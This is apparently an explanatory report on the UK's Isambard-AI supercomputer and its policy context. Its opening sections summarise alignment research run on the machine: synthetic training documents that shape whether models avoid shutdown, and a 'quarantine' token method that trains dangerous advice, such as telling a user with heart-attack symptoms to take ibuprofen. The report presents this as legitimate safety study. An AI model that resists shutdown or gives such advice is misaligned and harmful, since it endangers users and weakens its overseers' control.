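The team compared four models. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one model's data and well in the other's. The team gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often it chose the bad one. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in 2,671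 of the scenarios. The team used another 1,503 to test whether the documents also affected the models' choices in situations they didn't cover.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a large effect, which carried over to new questions and persisted through post-training, the later stage in which developers turn a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

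The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. Adding them made no difference on the held-back questions, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the ordinary one. The university's summary, that bad role models "did indeed produce misaligned behaviours", omits these results. The improvement from removing all discussion of AI is better evidence of harm.

The models are also small and were answering multiple-choice questions, which is weak evidence of how they would behave with real tools and real opportunities to misbehave. The team had the resources for only one training run of each kind, so some of the smaller differences may be chance. Good examples also lowered average scores across seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

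Adding good examples only in a final billion tokens of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models made bad choices 15% of the time with the late examples, compared with 13% when the examples were added throughout. Training on a billion tokens takes about 36 GPU hours at this scale, compared with 20,000 for a whole model. A later Geodesic project also intervened late, during midtraining, a stage between the main training on web text and post-training.

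The group thanks BriCS for access to its "Isambard Datacenter" and thanks two others for computing support, but doesn't say which models it trained in Bristol.

### A quarantine for bad behaviour

In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) studied whether earlier training can prepare a model to pick up good habits in post-training without the bad ones. Post-training data often teaches both together. For example, a set of programming examples might improve a model's coding but also teach it to cheat on tests. Models that learn one bad habit sometimes also become worse in unrelated ways.

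In inoculation prompting, an existing method, developers tell the model to behave badly during training, so that it links the bad behaviour to the instruction instead of adopting it in general. They then remove the instruction, but similar wording can bring the behaviour back. Geodesic tried replacing the instruction with a neologism, a new token with no previous meaning. Developers could decide exactly what it meant and block the model from producing it.

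The main experiment used a 120-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA that had not yet had any post-training, and went as follows:

1. The team trained it on 300 million tokens of synthetic documents about AI systems that misbehave in a special "quarantine" mode, marked by the new token, and behave well outside it. In one document, an AI in quarantine mode tells a user with jaw pain and a heavy left arm to rest and take ibuprofen. A note explains that in normal use it would send the person to a doctor. The team mixed in 300 million tokens of ordinary text so that the model would not forget what it knew.
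2. It taught the model to hold conversations, using 200,000 examples that never mentioned the quarantine.
3. It trained the model on about 18,000 examples of dangerous medical, financial and sports advice, while telling it that it was in quarantine mode. In four of the five versions, the answers also had a harmless style, such as German or Shakespearean English.
4. It removed the token and tested the model on 280 new requests for advice and on six broader tests of bad behaviour.

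A model trained with the main version of the method, which used documents covering several kinds of misbehaviour, gave bad advice 21% of the time. The rate was 49% for a model with the same later training and instructions but no quarantine documents. On the broader tests, the rates were 17% and 41%. The harmless styles learned in quarantine still carried over to normal use, but much of the bad behaviour did not.

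Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the advice questions and about equally well on the broader tests, and it needs no special documents. The team also tried quarantine documents about harmless quirks, such as an AI that turns every conversation to baking. These reduced bad behaviour on the broader tests by about 13 percentage points, compared with 20 for documents about unsafe behaviour. Much of the broader benefit may therefore come from having a special mode of any kind.

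The new method did better than inoculation prompting in one case. In a second set of experiments, the team used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training favours those that score well, and another AI gave high scores for dangerous advice. Only the model with the mixed quarantine documents stayed well behaved outside quarantine in every run, while inoculation prompting failed at least once. When the team also rewarded the model for following formatting instructions, inoculation prompting again did better.

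The quarantined behaviour also appeared without the special token. Telling the model in plain English that it was in "quarantine mode" raised the rate of bad advice from 21% to 51%, about as high as with no protection. The rate was 43% with "simulation mode" and 38% with "sandbox mode". Avoiding this kind of failure was one of the main reasons for inventing a token.

More data didn't reliably help. In a separate series of models, 300 million tokens of quarantine documents worked best, and 1.8 billion worked worse. The method was unreliable on a 30-billion-parameter model, and on a 550-billion-parameter one it improved only the broader results. Each test was a single exchange, and the experiment assumed that developers already know which part of their data is bad, which is often the hard part. The method needs more work before anyone relies on it, according to the paper, and the results support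 that conclusion.

This is still a good use of a public machine, because few small non-profits have the equipment for this work. One midtraining run takes little computing, at most about 300 GPU hours by the six-calculations rule. But training all the parameters of a 120-billion-parameter model typically takes around 1.9 terabytes of memory, which requires at least 20 of Isambard-AI's GPUs working together, and the study needed many versions of the model.

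### AISI as a source of computing time

The quarantine study also contains the clearest record of AISI giving an outside group computing time on Isambard-AI. O'Brien and colleagues write that the work was "made possible only by the generous support" of the institute in granting access to the machine. The group was not entirely independent of AISI, since one of the institute's researchers, David Demitri Africa, is an author of both Geodesic papers. The grant looks more like support for a research partner than the result of an open competition.

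That may be a sensible way to choose projects, because AISI's staff can judge this work better than most reviewers. But it is less open than UKRI's competitions, which publish their rules and the size of their awards. AISI grants are not among the public routes to the machine, so other safety researchers can't easily tell how to ask for one, how much computing time is available or why Geodesic received one.

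Acknowledgments only partly show which studies used Isambard-AI. AISI also funds outside research through a programme called the Alignment Project. Two studies it supported, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), acknowledge the programme but do not name any computer. The researchers may have used Isambard-AI, rented GPUs or used their own. The activation-monitor study acknowledges time on Isambard-AI but does not mention AISI.

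Authors also seldom report how many hours they used, and projects that fail or remain secret leave no public acknowledgment. Some of AISI's work concerns national security, so its public papers could account for most of its computing or very little of it. BriCS has to count GPU hours to run the machine, so the government could publish AISI's yearly total without revealing the subject of any secret project.

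## UK compute policy and the sovereignty dispute, 2024 to 2026

Isambard-AI was the first part of a larger plan. In autumn 2023 the Conservative government promised a further £500 million for the AIRR and £800 million for an "exascale" supercomputer in Edinburgh, able to reach an exaflop at the 64-bit precision that scientific simulations need. The new Labour government shelved both commitments in August 2024.

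### The August 2024 cancellations

The two parties still disagree about whether the £1.3 billion existed. According to BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*, DSIT said the Conservatives had promised the money without putting it in the department's budget. That November, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that nobody had been able to show him "a single piece of paper" from his department confirming the funding, and that he "did not cut anything, because the programme did not exist" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

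Andrew Griffith, his Conservative opposite number, had given a different account in the Commons in September. He said that UKRI was to pay for the Edinburgh machine from its budget of nearly £9 billion a year, according to Parallel Parliament's copy of the official record, *All 1 Debates between Dawn Butler and Andrew Griffith* (2024). The previous secretary of state had told UKRI's chief executive in writing that the machine was a priority. Griffith also told reporters that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year.

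Both accounts can be accurate, because Griffith was describing a priority and a budget big enough to cover it, while Kyle was talking about money the Treasury had set aside. But UKRI commits most of its budget to grants and institutes, so without new money the computer would have displaced other research. Griffith answered that UKRI's budget would have grown under a Conservative government, but no spending review had yet settled that. An underspend in one year couldn't have paid for a machine that takes several years to build and run. Kyle is more convincing on whether the project was funded, although not funding it was still his government's choice. The dispute continued into May 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025) records the Conservative Alan Mak calling the project "fully funded" and Kyle denying it again.

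Isambard-AI survived the cuts because its funding was already committed. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that the government had already distributed £300 million for the AIRR and that this part would continue. By then phase 1 was running and builders had been on the phase 2 site for two months. The University of Edinburgh had spent £31 million on a new wing for its planned machine but had no computer to put in it. If Bristol had signed its contract a year later, its machine might well have been cancelled too.

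### A target of twenty times

Kyle asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped organise the 2023 safety summit, to work out what the country needed. Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan followed in January 2025. With it, the government committed £1 billion to expand the AIRR's capacity at least 20 times by 2030, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). In June the government revived the Edinburgh machine with up to £750 million, nearly the amount it had withdrawn ten months earlier. On 17 July, the day Kyle opened Isambard-AI, DSIT published its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which combined the two commitments in a plan to spend up to £2 billion by 2030.

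The government aims to go from 21 to 420 "AI exaflops". The 21 is Isambard-AI's theoretical 8-bit speed, but DSIT doesn't specify a number format for the target. NVIDIA's later chips can also work with 4-bit numbers, at about twice their 8-bit speed. If the government counts 4-bit speed, it will need only about half as many chips to reach 420, and researchers who train models in 8 or 16 bits will get about half as much computing power as they would under an 8-bit target.

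The plan also depends on computing getting much cheaper. Isambard-AI cost £225 million for 21 exaflops, or about £10.7 million per exaflop. Buying another 399 exaflops for £1 billion would mean paying about £2.5 million for each, roughly three-quarters less. That looks achievable by 2030 with newer chips, and easier still if an exaflop is defined more loosely.

Most of the new capacity was due after 2026. DSIT planned to spend about £250 million on the AIRR at first and about £750 million from 2027, with annual spending passing £300 million in 2029. It wanted to buy some of the capacity from commercial cloud providers and to have private companies help build, and possibly run, new machines. It also promised AISI and the Sovereign AI unit guaranteed shares, which each would allocate as it saw fit. This lets AISI award computing time without an open competition, as it did with Geodesic.

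### What had arrived by December 2026

On 27 April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that Isambard-AI still had about 5,448 chips, "unchanged from launch". In the same answer Narayan said Dawn had about 1,024 chips, also the same as in July 2025.

Dawn was meant to be larger by then. In February Lloyd had told the Lords that the government was spending £36 million to expand it sixfold "by spring 2026". The result is probably Zenith, the newer Cambridge machine that replaced Dawn on UKRI's pages in October, which would make the expansion about six months late. AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in AI chips, has also joined the programme as a partner.

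Even a complete sixfold expansion of Dawn would bring the AIRR to only about 11% of its 420-exaflop target. This estimate generously counts each of Dawn's Intel chips as equal to one of Isambard-AI's, which would give the expanded Dawn about 24 exaflops and the whole AIRR about 46.

Meanwhile, the government has been promising more of the existing capacity to start-ups. The Sovereign AI fund said in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that in three months it had received over 200 applications for more than 67 million GPU hours, 1.4 times what Isambard-AI can supply in a year. Doubling the start-ups' share is a reasonable response, but until new machines arrive, the extra hours have to come from other users.

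The Roadmap scheduled Edinburgh's supercomputer to come online in early 2027, but the project is about a year behind. The buyers now expect to announce in early 2027 who will build the machine. EPCC (2026), the university's supercomputing centre, says that procurement began at the end of July 2026 and that the service should start in the first quarter of 2028. The building work is on schedule and will provide 24 MW for the computer, almost five times Bristol's limit. Mark Parsons, EPCC's director, complains that UKRI "inexplicably" decided to close ARCHER2, the existing national supercomputer in Edinburgh, more than 12 months before its replacement arrives. Isambard-AI can take some of ARCHER2's work, but only from scientists who have already rewritten their programs for GPUs.

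Electricity is a wider problem. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony, GridteamAI, 2026) reports that Ofgem, the energy regulator, counted about 73 GW of data centres waiting for a grid connection in Great Britain. Only about 2 GW is connected. DSIT forecast that the country would need at least 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, so much of the queue must be speculative, but serious projects have to wait in it too. *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (Euronews, 2026) describes one of them, a start-up's planned 50 to 90 MW site that is unrelated to the AIRR.

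This puts Bristol in an unusually good position. According to Olson's (2026) Bloomberg Opinion column, *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, the university wants to build a larger machine in the field opposite the car park and has secured access to ten times as much power. The government hasn't agreed to pay for the new machine. Ten times the present limit is 50 MW, which would be enough for about 216 exaflops on the government's measure with today's chips. Chips twice as efficient could meet the whole national target on one site.

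The University of Bristol is also preparing two smaller additions, the Bristol AI Data Facility (BRAID) and a set of inference services. The inference services would let people send questions to a model already running on the machine instead of booking GPUs and setting up their own. This would suit public bodies that want to use a model but don't need to train one, though the GPUs used for inference would be unavailable for research.

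### Six pounds for every pound

The strongest official figure in favour of more spending is a return of £6 for every £1. Salmon reports it as the central estimate in a study that BIST published alongside the AIRR evaluation, covering the UK's AI computing investments as a whole. London Economics probably produced this study too, since it won a £214,000 contract, running from December 2025 to March 2026, to develop a framework for quantifying such benefits (DSIT, 2025).

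Salmon gives the ratio but not the method used to calculate it, and a ratio like this depends almost entirely on the method. For example, an earlier estimate for ARCHER2, the University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent*, puts the machine's benefits at £4.2 billion over five years, against £100 million to build it and £400 million of research funding. About £3.7 billion of the benefit comes from academic research. That much economic benefit can't be observed so soon after the research, so economists usually estimate it by multiplying research spending by a factor taken from older studies of how public research raises productivity.

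If the £6 estimate was calculated in a similar way, it mostly restates the view that public research pays for itself. That view may well be true, but it wouldn't show that a pound spent on GPUs does more good than a pound spent on laboratories or salaries, which is the choice ministers face. The estimate must also be largely a forecast, since Isambard-AI had hardly opened when the contract began.

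A more useful question is what people would have done without the machine. Olson cites a May 2026 survey in which 87% of users said they were doing work that would be impossible without free access. The survey has the same weaknesses as the evaluation's user survey, but even if the true share were half that, the machine would be enabling a lot of extra research.

### How much computing does the country need?

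The consultancy Technopolis forecast for BIST that UK demand for AI computing would reach the equivalent of 1.1 trillion NVIDIA H100 GPU hours a year by 2031. According to Salmon's summary, demand today is 33 to 40 billion hours, and national programmes meet about 15% of it.

These last two figures can't describe the same thing. Fifteen per cent of 33 billion is about 5 billion hours, nearly 90 times the 57 million that Isambard-AI and Dawn could together supply at most, and no other national machine is close to large enough to make up the difference. The total is also hard to believe as a measure of computing inside the UK. It would take 3.8 million H100s running continuously, and at Isambard-AI's 920 watts per chip they would draw 3.5 GW. DSIT put the UK's total AI-capable data centre capacity at about 2 GW. Perhaps the hours include foreign data centres that serve British customers, or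 the 15% is a share of survey answers rather than of hours. Until BIST or Technopolis explains the difference, neither number is a sound basis for deciding how many machines to buy.

The forecast has other problems. It implies growth of about 30 times in five years, whereas in July 2025 the UK Government expected demand to grow 5.7 times by 2035. The two may measure demand differently, but they imply very different budgets. Technopolis also relied partly on a survey, Technopolis and London Economics' *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, which asked people about their current use and how they expected it to grow. Technopolis warned that users of the national machines were probably over-represented. These users get their computing free, so they have no financial reason to keep their predictions low.

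Usage of the machine is better evidence. Olson reports that Isambard-AI runs at more than 90% of capacity, with a little held back to prevent long queues. This largely settles whether GPUs were standing idle while UKRI turned applicants away. At that level of use, each GPU hour used costs the public about £1.17 to £1.40.

High use of a free service doesn't show how much its users value it, though. Simon McIntosh-Smith, the director of BriCS, told Olson that if the centre charged a fee, some socially valuable projects would have to give way. That is a good reason not to charge a hospital research group, but a weaker one for companies, which get about a quarter of the time. Even a small fee would show which of those 67 million hours the start-ups need.

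### What a sovereign computer protects against

Ministers and the university both call Isambard-AI "sovereign". DSIT defines sovereignty as being able to "act independently and effectively where it matters most", and explicitly rejects self-sufficiency as its meaning. In practice, this means computers that are in the UK and serve national priorities. Isambard-AI easily meets that standard, and the dispute is about whether DSIT's definition is strict enough.

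Olson makes the fullest case for Isambard-AI. A public body decides how the machine is used, so about three-quarters of its time goes to academic research, including work at Oxford on personalised cancer vaccines and at Imperial College London on a blood test for early Alzheimer's. A commercial owner would have no particular reason to prioritise this work.

She also argues that British companies could lose access to foreign AI models. In June 2026, she writes, the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. A British bank that had built its systems around one of them would have had no warning and no say in the decision. Cosine, one of the start-ups with time on Isambard-AI, is training a language model for banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers, and plans to offer it in early 2027. Customers could run it on their own servers and keep sensitive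 data in-house. Several British finance and defence companies are helping to decide its tasks and security standards.

A bank could get much of this protection without Bristol by downloading a Chinese model today, which nobody could switch off either. Olson raises this objection herself and replies that a domestic model gives the bank some influence over what the model learns. That is a strong reply for a weapons manufacturer, which may not be willing to run Chinese software at all, but a weaker one for a bank that wants to summarise reports. It will stay weak for the bank until Cosine's customers can compare its model with the free ones.

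The most obvious objection is that Isambard-AI relies on two American companies, NVIDIA and HPE. Buying from AMD or Intel as well would only spread the dependence across more American companies. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of AI, has compared several ways of providing public computing. The drawbacks it lists include the risk of "simply subsidising incumbent companies" and the failure to address supply-chain dependence.

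Olson answers that sovereignty is a matter of degree. NVIDIA depends on TSMC in Taiwan to make its chips, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, so no country controls the whole chain. But Taiwan and the Netherlands each control a step that everyone else needs, which gives them bargaining power. Britain's nearest equivalent is Arm, whose designs are in every processor in Isambard-AI, but the Japanese company SoftBank owns most of Arm.

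If a foreign government ordered companies to stop serving a model to foreign users, the order would take effect at once. If it banned chip sales, the chips already installed in Bristol would keep working for years, although spare parts and software updates would become a problem. Isambard-AI therefore protects its users quite well against a sudden loss of access to models. It does very little to protect them against a long loss of access to hardware, which would make the machine hard to replace.

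The government has also started to work on hardware, on a much longer timescale. In November 2026, its Sovereign AI fund and the British Business Bank invested in Fractile, a chip designer in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). DSIT also wants to reserve part of the AIRR for unusual new chips, so that British designers can show that they work. Foreign factories would still have to make the most advanced chips, because no British plant can.

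### Eleventh, fifteenth and the machines that aren't listed

Isambard-AI was still 11th on the TOP500 list in November 2025. A year later it was 15th, a modest fall for a machine that hadn't changed, and Dawn had fallen from 92nd to 117th. In February 2026 Lloyd described Isambard-AI as one of the world's top ten "public" supercomputers, which was fair at the time because companies owned two of the ten machines above it.

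Two other European machines use the same GH200 chip. Alps in Switzerland has about 10,750 of them, twice as many as Isambard-AI, and scores 435 petaflops on Linpack against Isambard-AI's 216. JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000 and reached 1,000 petaflops in 2025, which makes Britain's largest public AI machine less than a quarter of its size. EuroHPC, the European supercomputing partnership, has also awarded a €387 million contract for another machine, LUMI-AI (Kelly, 2026, *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*). The French state owns the lead supplier, Bull, and so has more control over it than Britain has over HPE, though Bull has to buy its AI chips from another company.

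The TOP500 list is a poor guide to how public machines compare with those of AI companies, because most of the companies aren't on it. Entry is voluntary, so a machine ranked fifteenth in the world is fifteenth only among those whose owners chose to enter. An operator that enters has to take a large part of its machine away from paying work to run Linpack, then publish the result, which shows competitors how much computing it has. Linpack also measures 64-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. A high rank brings a university prestige but is worth almost nothing to an AI company.

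Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 NVIDIA chips at a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee, Olson writes, about 40 times as many as Isambard-AI has. The cluster is not on the 2025 lists, but if each chip scored as well on Linpack as one in Bristol, it would reach about 9,000 petaflops, roughly five times the score of the fastest machine listed. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) argues that by 2030 only a handful of countries will have the money, computing and power needed to lead in AI.

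McIntosh-Smith doesn't dispute the gap. "You can still build something that's good enough," he told Olson, and many customers seem to agree. In a Capgemini survey of about 260 executives at large companies, 58% planned to use more small, specialised models within a year. This suggests that small models are useful, but not that anyone needs them to be British. McIntosh-Smith is also not a neutral judge, because he runs the machine and wants funding for the next one.

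There is some tension between saying that a machine of this size is good enough and asking for one with ten times the power. The best way to reconcile them is to assume that the larger machine would mostly serve more projects rather than bigger models, and the evidence of heavy use supports that. The other reason for a new machine is the age of the present one's GPUs, which use the H100 design that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. If the government ordered a successor in 2027 and Bristol took 21 months again, the successor would open in late 2028 or 2029, when that design would be six or seven years old.
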